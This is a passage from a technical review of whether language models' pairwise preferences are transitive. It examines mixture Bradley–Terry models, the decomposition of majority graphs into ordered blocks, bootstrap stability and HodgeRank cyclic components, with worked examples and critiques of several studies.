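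The claim that coherence grows with scale has held up less well. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity less than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, but it is newer as well as larger. Qwen 3.6 35B had about twice the excess violations of Qwen 2.5 14B on moral dilemmas, but almost none on city populations. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of the seven models, had the most excess violations on every task even though it is a reasoning model.

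### Testing a single ranking directly

Chawla and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of the single-ranking explanation. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks have right answers (which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two are matters of judgment (which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit).

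Their test starts from the assumption that each item has a fixed score and that the model adds random noise to both scores before picking the higher one. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the choice probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and strong stochastic transitivity must hold. Any shortfall in the observed choices would then be sampling error. This is the assumption behind their simulated tables, in which the choice probability is a rising function g of the gap in Borda scores:

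P(x over y) = g(b(x) − b(y)), with g(0) = 1/2

The real tables had larger deficits than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. The result held when the team repeated the test within each wording and order. In most of these repeats, none of the 1,000 simulated tables had a deficit as large as the real one. The repeats matter because a model could have a different ranking for each wording, and averaging over wordings could then produce violations that don't appear within any single wording.

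How much this rules out depends on the kind of noise. Random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models do, but their definition includes only models with this kind of noise. The usual definition is wider and also allows correlated noise, which can produce choices like the adviser's that violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

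Independent noise doesn't guarantee strong stochastic transitivity either if it is larger for some items than for others. Take three jokes with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The language model is quite unsure about the first joke (a standard deviation of 3) and almost certain about the other two (0.1). With normally distributed noise, it picks the first joke over the second 63% of the time, the second over the third practically always, and the first over the third 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require close to 100% for the last pair, so a single ranking with no cycles can show a shortfall of 0.25. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model also gives each item its own variance, so a failed test doesn't refute their model unless the violations include real cycles.

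The true scores are unknown, so the test also has to approximate the gaps between them with gaps in Borda scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this for scores that lie close together, but it can fail for widely spread scores. Suppose that, under the Bradley–Terry model, 47 of 50 items have a score of 0 and the other three have scores of 0.2, 4 and 6. The top item beats the runner-up 88% of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.03. The item at 0.2 has a Borda score 0.05 above the items at 0 and beats each of them only 55% of the time. No rising curve can fit both pairs, even though these choices follow a single ranking perfectly.

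It is unclear how often this would cause a false alarm. The team doesn't report trying the test on simulated choices from a known single ranking, which would be an easy check. If the average shortfall exceeds the simulated one by 0.09, the difference seems too large to come from the approximation alone, but a difference of 0.0002 could have almost any cause.

According to the paper's main text, an average of 5.7% of triads in DeepSeek-R1's choices between cities violate strong stochastic transitivity, but an appendix gives a rate of 42%. The two figures are presumably based on different rules for what counts as a violation.

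### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

If one ranking can't explain the cycles, several might. Chawla and colleagues draw on a result about elections, usually credited to Condorcet, that a group of voters can produce circular majorities even when each voter has a consistent ranking. They suggest that a language model may contain something like a group of voters, since it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values.

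Their *mixture Bradley–Terry model* has up to five components, each with its own score for every item. For each answer, the language model supposedly draws component k with probability π_k. It then either flips a fair coin, with probability α_k, or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's scores:

P(x over y) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · e^s_k(x) / (e^s_k(x) + e^s_k(y))]

The coin flips allow for cases in which a model says that it is choosing at random.

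Two components can be enough for a cycle, but not if both are strict rankings, because the one the model uses more often then decides every majority. In this invented example, the model uses the first component for 60% of its answers, with scores of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. For the other 40%, it always follows the ranking B, C, A.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component (60%) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
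| Second component (40%) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The combined majorities form a cycle even though neither component does. They are also narrow, as the majorities in any such mixture must be on average.

The team counts components by taking the exponential of the entropy of their weights. This effective count is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. For example, the fit to human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas has components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so its effective count is 2.6. The next table shows the effective count for each language model, followed by the excess deficit from the test of a single ranking.

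| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89; 0.078 | 4.08; 0.021 | 1.64*; 0.024 | 2.99; 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86; 0.026 | 1.99; 0.019 | 2.00; 0.012 | 2.18; 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93; 0.086 | 1.00; 0.041 | 1.00; 0.028 | 1.00; 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00; 0.033 | 1.00; 0.031 | 3.12; 0.011 | 1.00; 0.011 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43; 0.092 | 1.00; 0.077 | 3.49*; 0.058 | 4.86; 0.063 |
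| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81*; 0.039 | 4.48; 0.055 | 1.88; 0.038 | 3.03; 0.030 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85; 0.086 | 2.97*; – | 1.00; 0.017 | 1.11; 0.0002 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly, and a dash marks a missing deficit.

Some of the components make sense as moral views. The largest human component corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals, and the second to sparing doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single component resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's components resemble neither, and one of them corresponds to sparing pregnant women but sacrificing the child in a stroller.

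Combined rankings can hide such differences. Chawla and colleagues report pairs of models whose overall rankings agree while some of their components disagree, and other pairs for which the reverse is true.

The team split the item pairs into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, to check that the extra components don't just fit noise. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out choice probabilities at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The improvement was largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and there was little or no improvement on jokes and city populations.

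### Are the fitted components real?

The predictions on held-back pairs are the best evidence for the mixture, because a model with too many scores usually predicts new pairs worse. Chawla and colleagues also say that the mixture does better exactly where the data have several components, but their own counts don't support this. They describe jokes and city populations as close to single-component, yet five of the seven models have more than one component on jokes and four have at least two on populations. OLMo has an effective count of 4.86 on populations, nearly the maximum.

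The component counts also don't track the violations they should explain. In eight combinations of model and task, the fit found a single component although the earlier test had found more violations than a single ranking should produce. These include Gemma 4's moral choices and a more extreme case, OLMo's choices between isotopes, which have the fifth-largest excess in the table. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between component count and excess deficit is only about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

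Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture model can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise. They also mention a third explanation from the literature on choice, in which people compare items on several dimensions at once. In a runaway-car dilemma, a language model might go by age when one of the people is old, and by occupation when both are adults of working age. A rule like this can produce the same circular choices every time. The team compared the mixture model only with single-ranking models, which can't produce cycles. A comparison with another model that allows cycles would have been more informative.

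The number of components is also somewhat uncertain. The team simulated choices from known mixtures and checked whether the fit recovered the components. Recovery was nearly perfect with one component. With five, the largest component was still accurate, but the small ones were much less so, and similar components were hard to separate. The main text says that recovery is faithful for up to four components, although the simulations covered only one, two, three and five. Four of the counts in the table are above 4, where recovery is weakest, and close to the team's limit of five. A count near the limit may mean that the language model has about five rankings, or that a mixture is the wrong kind of model and the fit used every component allowed.

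A more basic problem is that each answer comes from a separate query, so the data contain only one choice per draw of a component. Different mixtures can therefore produce identical data. An even mix of the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A gives 0.5 for every pair, as does an even mix of A > C > B and B > C > A, or choosing by coin flip. The fit can separate the components only because it assumes each follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated data followed that formula by construction, but nobody knows whether a language model's choices do.

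Some of the components may come from the prompts. The mixture fit combines each pair's wins across four wordings and both orders, and half of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If a model had one ranking as a comedian and another without a role, the fit could produce two components, though a user who always wrote the same prompt would see only one ranking. The team repeated its test of a single ranking within each wording and order, but the component counts come from the combined data.

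On tasks with right answers, several components clearly don't mean that a model has several sets of values. OLMo has twice as many effective components for city sizes as for moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. For example, one component ranks Denver far too high. Their interpretation seems reasonable, but it means the component count alone can't show whether a model has several sets of values or just makes persistent errors.

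### What no mixture can do

The mixture Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the triangle inequality, however many components it has. Each component's choice probabilities can come from a random mix of rankings, and so can the 50/50 choices of a coin flip. Averaging them gives the choice probabilities of another mix of rankings, and any such mix satisfies the triangle inequality.

Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets of moral choices passed that test. For the other 47, no mixture Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, however many components it has. This seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures often explain models' choices better than a single ranking does.

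### Do the two studies really conflict?

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture fits the choices perfectly. Both results can be true, because a mixture can improve on a single ranking and still be wrong. The 47 failures also rule out a single Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, so they don't support the single-ranking explanation either.

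The studies also differ in ways that make a mixture look better in one than in the other:

- **Precision.** Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities from the first token, so a tiny excess counts as a failure. Chawla and colleagues counted sampled answers and measured prediction error, which hardly changes when a mixture misses by 0.01.
- **Averaging.** Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. The mixture fit of Chawla and colleagues combines eight versions of each question, and averaging can turn failures into a pass, as it did for Gemini's moral choices.
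- **Reasoning.** Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off. Several of the models in the other study reasoned before they answered. If a model takes up one moral view or another while it writes, its first token may not show this.
- **Items.** Seven one-sentence descriptions form 35 triads. Fifty items form 19,600, and with so many, even a good mixture would be unlikely to fit all of them exactly.
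- **Models.** One study used mostly large commercial models, the other open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. No model appears in both.

A mixture of rankings needs the same weights for every pair, and the difference in reasoning can rescue it only if that requirement is dropped. A model may think about fitness when it compares an athlete with an executive, and about age when it compares an executive with an old woman. If the pair influences which view the model takes, the weights change from pair to pair and the triangle inequality no longer applies. But then the explanation can't be shown to be false, because two opposite rankings, with weights chosen freely for each pair, can reproduce every possible table of wins.

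The 24 sets with cycles are the hardest for either explanation to account for. All of them failed the mixture test, and the cycles can't be sampling error because there was no sampling.

A single ranking with the same independent noise for every item is probably wrong in detail for most of these models, even where it predicts choices well. A fixed mixture of rankings is a plausible improvement for some models, particularly on moral dilemmas, but it fails for many of the choices that were made without reasoning and measured exactly.

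### The test that would decide

To settle the question, an experiment would run the mixture test on repeated choices, with the same models and items, one fixed wording and order at a time, and reasoning switched on and off. Regenwetter and colleagues ask for "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt" before claiming that a person has intransitive preferences. That standard is hard to meet with people, because they get tired and remember their answers, but with a language model the main obstacle is the cost of the runs.

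In a mixture of rankings, the three choice probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2. If the true sum were 2.2, about 90 runs per pair would give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 2, while a sum of 2.05 would require about 1,600. With thousands of triads, the analysis would also have to correct for multiple testing or test all the pairs jointly. If clear violations of this limit were common in a fixed condition, no mixture with fixed weights could explain the choices. If they appeared only with reasoning switched off, both studies could be right about their own models.

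Passing the test would not show which rankings the model uses, or whether it uses any. To find out, an experimenter needs several choices from the same draw. The experimenter could have the model write a short statement of what matters in such choices before it sees any items, then ask about every pair separately, continuing from that statement each time. The experimenter would then repeat this with many statements. This would be better than asking many questions in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and may stick to them to be consistent.

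If the model switches between a few rankings, the choices after each statement should be transitive, and the same few rankings should recur. The choice probabilities averaged over the statements should also match those from ordinary prompts. If they don't, the statements have probably created the rankings instead of revealing them.

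## Can the cycles be confined to blocks of items?

Cycles do less harm if they are confined to a few items. In the six-item table, the model's majority choices form a cycle among B, C and D, but A beats all three, and all three beat E and F. The cycle therefore leaves only the order of B, C and D undecided.

By a theorem from graph theory, every complete majority graph without ties splits in exactly one way into blocks that stand in a strict order, with every cycle inside a block. *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice* (Amendola and Settepanella, 2018) states these facts in a summary of the theory of tournaments, which are graphs with one arrow between every two items.

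### Why the blocks have an order

Say that x *reaches* y if you can get from x to y by following arrows. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Two items share a block if each reaches the other. If x shares a block with y, and y with z, then x reaches z through y, and z reaches x the same way, so x and z share a block too. No item can therefore belong to two blocks, and there is only one way to split the graph.
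2. Following a cycle all the way round leads from any of its items to any other. All the items of a cycle therefore share a block.
3. All arrows between two blocks point the same way. Suppose one arrow led from p in block P to q in block Q, and another led from Q back to P. Then q could reach p by going through Q to the start of the second arrow, along it, and through P to p. That would put p and q in the same block, which contradicts the assumption.
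4. Every pair has an arrow, so for any two blocks, all of one beats all of the other. The blocks can't form a cycle among themselves, because their items would then all reach one another and make up a single block. Without cycles, the blocks have a strict ranking.

Only the last step needs a complete graph. If some pairs are tied or missing, every cycle still lies inside a block, but two blocks may have no arrow between them and so no order. For example, if E and F had tied 10–10, neither would rank above the other.

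The arrows can't be used to rank one item in a block above another, because following them leads from each item to all the others. Amendola and Settepanella add that every item in a block of M items lies on cycles of every length from 3 to M, so at least one cycle includes every item in the block.

The theorem holds for any complete graph, including one made by coin flips, so a split into ordered blocks is not a discovery about a language model. An experiment can measure the number of blocks and their sizes.

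### Finding the blocks from the number of wins

You can find the blocks from the items' Copeland scores alone. If you sort the items from lowest score to highest, a block ends at the kth item whenever the first k scores add up to k(k − 1)/2.

This works because k items form k(k − 1)/2 pairs among themselves, and each of these pairs gives one of them a win. Their total can't be lower than that, and it is higher if any of them beats an item outside the group. When the total equals k(k − 1)/2, the k items lose to everything above them, so no arrow leads back up. For the six-item table, the calculation looks like this:

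| k | Item added | Copeland score | Running total | k(k − 1)/2 | Line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | E | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | B | 3 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 4 | C | 3 | 7 | 6 | no |
| 5 | D | 3 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 6 | A | 5 | 15 | 15 | yes |

The blocks, from top to bottom, are {A}, {B, C, D}, {E} and {F}. Any ranking method that keeps the blocks in this order will put A first and F last, however it orders B, C and D.

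Counting wins doesn't work if there are ties or missing pairs. Finding the blocks then requires a general search such as Tarjan's algorithm, which follows the arrows from item to item.

### One reversed arrow

A beat F in 12 of 20 runs. If the true probability of choosing A over F is 0.6, a fresh set of 20 runs would give F the majority 13% of the time. If that happened and no other majority changed, A's Copeland score would fall to 4 and F's would rise to 1, making the running totals 1, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 15. Each of the first five totals would be too high for a block to end there, so all six items would form one block. The cycle A → B → C → D → E → F → A would pass through all of them.

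The number of circular triads rises from one to five, because A and F now form a circular triad with each of B, C, D and E. This lowers ζ from 0.875 to 0.375, the average for choices made by coin flip.

The next table shows the effect of reversing any one of the fifteen arrows.

| Reversed arrow | Runs won, of 20 | New blocks, from the top |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, C or D | 11, 11, 12 | {A, B, C, D}, {E}, {F} |
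| A over E | 11 | {A, B, C, D, E}, {F} |
| A over F | 12 | all six in one block |
| B over C, C over D, or D over B | 16, 15, 14 | six single items |
| B, C or D over E | 19, 18, 17 | {A}, {B, C, D, E}, {F} |
| B, C or D over F | 19, 19, 18 | {A}, {B, C, D, E, F} |
| E over F | 13 | {A}, {B, C, D}, {F}, {E} |

Reversing an arrow between two blocks merges them and every block between them into one. The only exception is two adjacent single-item blocks, such as E and F, which swap places. The number of blocks merged therefore depends on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. This table's blocks are most vulnerable at A, whose near-even results against distant items could easily reverse.

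Larger sets are even more vulnerable. In the earlier example of 50 items that follow one ranking except that the last beats the first, all 50 are in one block, although only 48 triads are circular and ζ is 0.99. No single block of 50 can have fewer circular triads, since a block of M items always has at least M − 2. (The proof removes items one at a time. A block of M items has a cycle through M − 1 of them, so those M − 1 items still form a block if you take out the one that is left. The removed item was itself on at least one circular triad, so each removal costs at least one, until only a single circular triad remains.)

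### How large are blocks by chance?

If a model chooses by coin flip, its majority graph usually forms a single block. Amendola and Settepanella give the probabilities.

| Items | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of one single block | 25% | 37.5% | 53% | 68% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 99.7% |

They come from a formula that subtracts every way of having more than one block:

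P(M) = 1 − Σ C(M,i) · P(i) / 2^(i(M − i)), for i from 1 to M − 1

Each term is the probability that the lowest block has exactly i items. There are C(M,i) ways to choose these items, they form a block with probability P(i), and they must lose all i(M − i) of their pairs with the other items. When there are many items, the most likely reason they don't form a single block is that one item wins or loses all its pairs. The chance of this is about M/2^(M − 2), or 2 in 10 trillion for 50 items.

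We can learn little from one large block, since it could come from a nearly perfect ranking with one reversed choice or from no preferences at all. Small blocks are more informative, because if choices among seven items were made by coin flip, all blocks would have three or fewer items only 0.7% of the time.

A model that has a ranking can also produce a huge block. Suppose a model follows one ranking of 50 items, but a random 2% of its majorities go the wrong way. A block can end after the 25th item of that ranking only if all 625 pairs across that point go the right way, and the probability of that is about 3 in a million. If only neighbours in the ranking are wrongly ordered, the blocks stay tiny. In a large set, the size of the blocks mostly reflects how far apart the wrongly ordered items are in the ranking.

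### Moral choices mostly have small blocks

Wasson and colleagues don't report blocks, but their counts of circular triads limit how large the blocks can be. A set with exactly one circular triad must have one block of three and otherwise only single items. Their counts imply that at least 14 of the 24 sets with a cycle have exactly one circular triad. Together with the 36 sets that have no cycle, at least 50 of the 60 sets have no block larger than three. If the choices were made by coin flip, fewer than one such set would be expected.

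A block of all seven principles must contain at least five circular triads, and at most two of the 60 sets have that many. If the models had chosen at random, about 48 of the sets would have formed a block of all seven. So in these sets, the cycles are confined to a few principles at a time, at least within one set of descriptions shown in one order.

When Llama 4's choices are averaged over 12 sets, the cycles can no longer be confined to a smaller block. The average has 11 circular triads, and six items can have at most 8, so all seven principles must be in one block. A similar argument applies to the worst document in the earlier study of summary judges, where Mistral Small's choices among eight summaries had 17 circular triads. Seven items can have at most 14, so no summary was clearly above or below the rest.

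### Blocks as tied tiers

A block can also be treated as a tier of tied items. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) does this when ranking search results with a language model. The model sorts 10 or 20 documents per call, and each sorted list supplies an arrow for every pair in it. The algorithm joins the lists into one graph. If one list puts x above y and another puts y above z, the algorithm infers that x is above z without asking the model.

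A document's position depends on how many others reach it. In the six-item table, that number is 0 for A, 3 for each of B, C and D, 4 for E and 5 for F. Members of a block always get the same number, so they tie.

For each query, a keyword-matching method called BM25 first picks 100 documents, and the algorithm stops once it has settled the top ten. The next table gives per-query averages for GPT-4.1 over 43 queries. The last row follows from the number of blocks and their average size.

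| | 10 documents per call | 20 documents per call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Blocks, including single documents | 93.7 | 85.3 |
| Average size of the blocks with several documents | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Documents in those blocks | 9 | 18 |

The cycles seem to involve only 9 or 18 of the 100 documents, but the algorithm never compared most pairs. At 45 pairs per call, 13.4 calls cover at most 12% of the 4,950 pairs, and the longer lists cover at most 25%. Adding arrows to a graph can merge blocks but never split them, so a complete comparison could show much larger blocks.

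The number of pairs compared could also help explain the difference between the two columns. The longer lists involve up to twice as many pairs in total, so they could produce more cycles even if the models' choices were just as accurate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models overlook documents in the middle of long lists, which would make longer lists less consistent.

Documents in the same block tend to be similar. With 10 documents per call, the standard deviation of their BM25 scores was 0.61, compared with 1.03 for neighbouring groups of the same size. This similarity helps confine cycles, since errors between similar documents merge few blocks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that cycles reflect real similarity rather than noise, but the similarity doesn't rule out noise, because random errors are also most common between documents of nearly equal relevance.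 The method assumes that the model has one fixed answer for every pair, so it can't distinguish near-ties from stable cycles.

For search, this may not matter much. Ranking 10 documents per call was almost as good as ranking by pairwise comparisons (56.9 against 57.0 on a standard 100-point measure, averaged over two models) and used about an eighth of the tokens. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong arrow could turn a long chain into one block, but they think this is rare with capable models.

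### Two-way arrows

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max, at temperature 0, judge seven language models' answers to each question in five test sets. Their result is much less reassuring. On average, 67.96% of the answers were in what they call non-transitive blocks.

The figure depends heavily on how the graph was drawn. The judge was given each pair in both orders. If it chose the same answer both times, the pair got a one-way arrow. If its choice changed with the order, the pair got an arrow in each direction, which means a tie. A block counts as non-transitive if it has more than two answers and at least one of its pairs is not a tie.

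Two-way arrows enlarge blocks because each contains an arrow that points back up the ranking. Suppose the judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its choice between the best and the worst depends on the order in which they are presented. The two-way arrow between them puts all seven in one block, so 100% of the answers count as non-transitive, although no triad is circular. If only the choice between two neighbours in the ranking depended on presentation order, the share would be 0%.

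The chance level is also very high. If a judge chose by coin flip and there were no ties, on average 96% of the answers in a set of seven would be in blocks of three or more. If it flipped a new coin for each order in which a pair was shown, half of the pairs would be ties and the share would exceed 99.9%. So 68% is clearly better than chance, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had 82%.

A low share doesn't prove that a judge is good. A judge that always picked the first answer would tie every pair. It would score 0%, because Yu and colleagues exclude blocks made up entirely of ties. When they let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties itself, the average share rose to 77%, as expected if ties enlarge the blocks.

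Yu and colleagues also used the blocks to clean training data. They collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on answers from 14 other models and ranked the answers inside each block by number of wins. They discarded every verdict that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. The average non-transitive share was 50.50% for Qwen2.5-7B models trained on the cleaned data, compared with 64.28% for those trained on the full data.

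Discarding a random 20% instead made almost no difference. When each model judged test questions from the same source as its training data, the average share was 60% with the full data, 60% after random removal and 47% after cleaning. The drop after cleaning therefore depended on which verdicts were removed, not just on having less data.

This doesn't show that the cleaned models have fewer circular preferences. Whenever a verdict changed with the order, the filter removed at least one of the two conflicting answers, so the models may simply have learned to depend less on the order. That would reduce the number of two-way arrows and shrink the blocks. A separate count of cycles made of ordinary arrows would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give one. Agreement with human judges barely changed, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

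### A majority or a single win?

Chawla and colleagues took their runaway-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. The human data covered 60 items, each a type of pedestrian combined with a crossing signal. They report that the graph of human votes split into a block of 54 items and a block of 6, and they drew their 50 items from the larger block. At first sight, these blocks suggest that people's moral choices are full of cycles.

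An arrow in the graph almost certainly means that one item beat the other at least once, not that it won a majority of their comparisons. The description of the graph doesn't specify this, but the team wanted to make sure that Bradley–Terry scores exist for all the items. If a group of items won all its comparisons with the rest, the best-fitting scores would move infinitely far apart. This can't happen if the graph of single wins forms a single block.

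The jokes point the same way. The original collection has 4,030 jokes, each compared with 14 others, and its graph formed a single block. If arrows stood for majorities, every one of the 4,030 jokes would have had to win at least one pair and lose at least one. That is unlikely if some jokes are much funnier than others. (Even with coin flips, there would be about a 40% chance that some joke won all its pairs or lost all of them.)

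When a single win is enough to draw an arrow, two items can share a block even if one nearly always beats the other. In the six-item table, every item won at least one run against every other, so all six would be in one block, although B, C and D each beat E and F in at least 17 of 20 runs. The 54 items could therefore still follow a perfect majority ranking. The other 6 may have won or lost every recorded comparison with them, or may never have been compared with them.

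### Do the blocks survive resampling?

More runs should break up a block that consists of close calls, but not one with a systematic cause. For example, Yu and colleagues imagine a judge that prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of rigour, vividness and richness. Suppose A ranks first on rigour, second on vividness and third on richness, while B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, however many times the judge compares them.

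If more runs are too expensive, the *bootstrap* gives an idea of how stable the blocks are. It treats the recorded runs as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them:

1. For each pair, draw as many runs as the experiment made, at random, from the runs recorded for that pair. The same run may come up more than once. If the experiment used several wordings or orders, do this separately within each.
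2. Take the majority for each pair, break exact ties by coin flip, and find the blocks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report how often each two items share a block.

The six-item table is small enough to calculate the result without simulation.

| Items | How often they share a block |
|---|---|
| Any two of B, C and D | 98% |
| A with B, C or D | 77% |
| A with E | 44% |
| B, C or D with E | 43% |
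| A with F | 21% |
| B, C or D with F | 20% |
| E with F | 20% |

The original order of blocks, {A}, {B, C, D}, {E}, {F}, recurs in only 17% of the samples. A single block of all six items is slightly more common, at 19%. Nearly all of this instability comes from A. The cycle among B, C and D appears in 96% of the samples, and in almost all of those, the block {B, C, D} stays above E and F when A is removed.

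The 98% for B, C and D is the share of bootstrap samples in which they form a block, not the probability that they really do. The bootstrap treats the observed 14–6 result for D over B as the true rate, but a model with no preference between the two would give D at least 14 wins about 6% of the time. It also treats a 20–0 result as certain, because every new sample of those runs is 20–0 again. At temperature 0, the runs may all be identical, so resampling them would show no variation. Resampling also adds a second round of sampling error, which reverses close results more often, so two items can share a block in many samples even if the model's true preferences are transitive.

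No published study seems to have applied this check to blocks, but some have used resampling in related ways. Chawla and colleagues drew their 1,000 simulated tables from a fitted single ranking, not from the observed runs, so their procedure doesn't measure stability. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya developed a bootstrap for the Kendall–Smith coefficient ζ that first tests whether circular triads are spread evenly over the items, then chooses the matching method for a confidence interval. The interval covers uncertainty from the sampling of items, and it applies to the number of circular triads, not their location.

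A stricter check keeps a one-way arrow only where the majority is statistically established and draws arrows in both directions between all other pairs. If all the one-way arrows are right, the resulting graph contains every true arrow. Any extra arrows can only merge blocks, so every true block lies inside one of the graph's blocks. With the threshold corrected for the number of pairs, this holds with at least 95% confidence.

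In the six-item table, only the wins of B, C and D over E and F meet that threshold. A has two-way arrows to every other item, so all six are in one block. Without A, the cautious blocks are {B, C, D} and {E, F}, in that order. An experimenter who can do only a limited number of extra runs should test A's five pairs first, because they join the two blocks.

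## Can the cycles be traced to particular items or triples?

Finding a block narrows down where the cycles are, but it doesn't show which of the block's items or triads cause them. The majority graph can't locate the causes more precisely because it ignores how strongly the model prefers one item to another. Methods for tracing the cycles start from those strengths. They split these strengths into a part that item scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, then try to attribute the remainder to particular triads or items.

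### Scores plus a cyclic part

Let the *strength* of x over y be the log-odds of choosing x, so that an even choice has a strength of 0 and reversing the pair flips the sign. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every strength is a difference between two scores, and the scores cancel around a triad:

(s(x) − s(y)) + (s(y) − s(z)) + (s(z) − s(x)) = 0

If the strengths around a triad don't add up to zero, no scores can produce them. In the six-item table, the strengths of B over C, C over D and D over B are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85, which add up to 3.33.

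Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, call this sum the triad's *curl*. Their method, HodgeRank, uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the observed strengths. If the model has compared every pair equally often, an item's score is simply the sum of its strengths against the other items, divided by the number of items. Whatever the scores fail to reproduce is the cyclic part. For B, C and D alone, the scores are 0.18, −0.10 and −0.08, which gives this split:

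| | Strength | Difference of scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| C over D | 1.10 | −0.01 | 1.11 |
| D over B | 0.85 | −0.26 | 1.11 |

Each pair has the same cyclic part, equal to a third of the curl. The split into a score part and a cyclic part is unique, and the squares of the two parts, summed over the three pairs, add up to the sum of the squared strengths. The cyclic part accounts for 3.70 of the total of 3.85, or 96%, so scores explain only about 4% of the total for these three items.

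With 20 runs per pair, the curl of 3.33 has a standard error of about 0.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same runs are weaker evidence for the cycle itself, because they don't establish that D beats B more than half the time, which the cycle requires.

If strength is measured in log-odds, a unanimous result such as 20 wins out of 20 has infinite strength. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, which makes the strength 3.7. Another is to measure strength as the choice probability minus one half. With this measure, the least-squares scores for a complete table put the items in Borda order, and Jiang and colleagues present their method as an extension of Borda's to tables with gaps.

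### A cyclic part without a cycle

In Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, a three-item example shows that choices can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Suppose that x, y and z have scores a distance g apart, and that a cyclic part c runs from x to y to z and back to x. The strengths are then:

- x over y: g + c
- y over z: g + c
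- x over z: 2g − c

The majorities form a cycle only if c is larger than 2g. If c is between g/2 and 2g, the majorities still put the items in a consistent order, but strong stochastic transitivity fails. If c is g/2 or less, it holds, although scores can fit the choices exactly only if c is zero.

Bob's adviser has choice probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70%, which give g = 1.01 and c = 1.18 and put him in the middle range. His curl is 3.55, larger than that of B, C and D, but his choices contain no cycle.

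The same thing happens in the full six-item table. Its cyclic part accounts for 24% of the squared strength. About half of that is on A's five pairs, and 37% is on the three pairs among B, C and D. A isn't on any cycle, because it beats every other item. But it beats them all by about the same narrow margin, even though the model strongly prefers B, C and D to E and F, and no score for A can reproduce those margins. The triad of A, B and E therefore has a curl of 2.94, although it isn't circular. Singh and Davidov call every triad with a nonzero curl "cyclic", so their counts of cyclic triads can't be compared with counts of circular triads.

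### Long cycles and missing pairs

If an experiment leaves some pairs out, the cyclic part can include cycles that don't show up in any triad. Suppose a model compares four items only in a ring and prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, each with a strength of 1. The strengths around the ring add up to 4, so no scores fit. But no triad has all three pairs compared, so there is no curl to compute. Jiang and colleagues call this the *harmonic* part and treat it as global inconsistency, while they treat the part built from triads as local.

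The harmonic part disappears once the model has compared every pair. Adding a result for W and Y splits the ring into the triads W–X–Y and W–Y–Z. The strength of the W–Y preference counts once in each direction and cancels, so the two triads' curls must add up to 4. The harmonic part therefore depends on which pairs the experimenter queried as well as on the model. It could appear in the partly filled table of Mazeika and colleagues, but not in the complete tables of Chawla and colleagues.

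Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the inconsistency is mostly local, meaning that the cycles can be built from triads, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of distant ones can be trusted. In their example, diners may disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. They offer this only as a rough reading, and it can't hold for complete tables, where the inconsistency is always local but need not involve neighbours in the ranking. For example, if a model follows a ranking of 50 items except that it picks the last over the first, the whole cyclic part is made of triads, but the unreliable pair is the most distant one.

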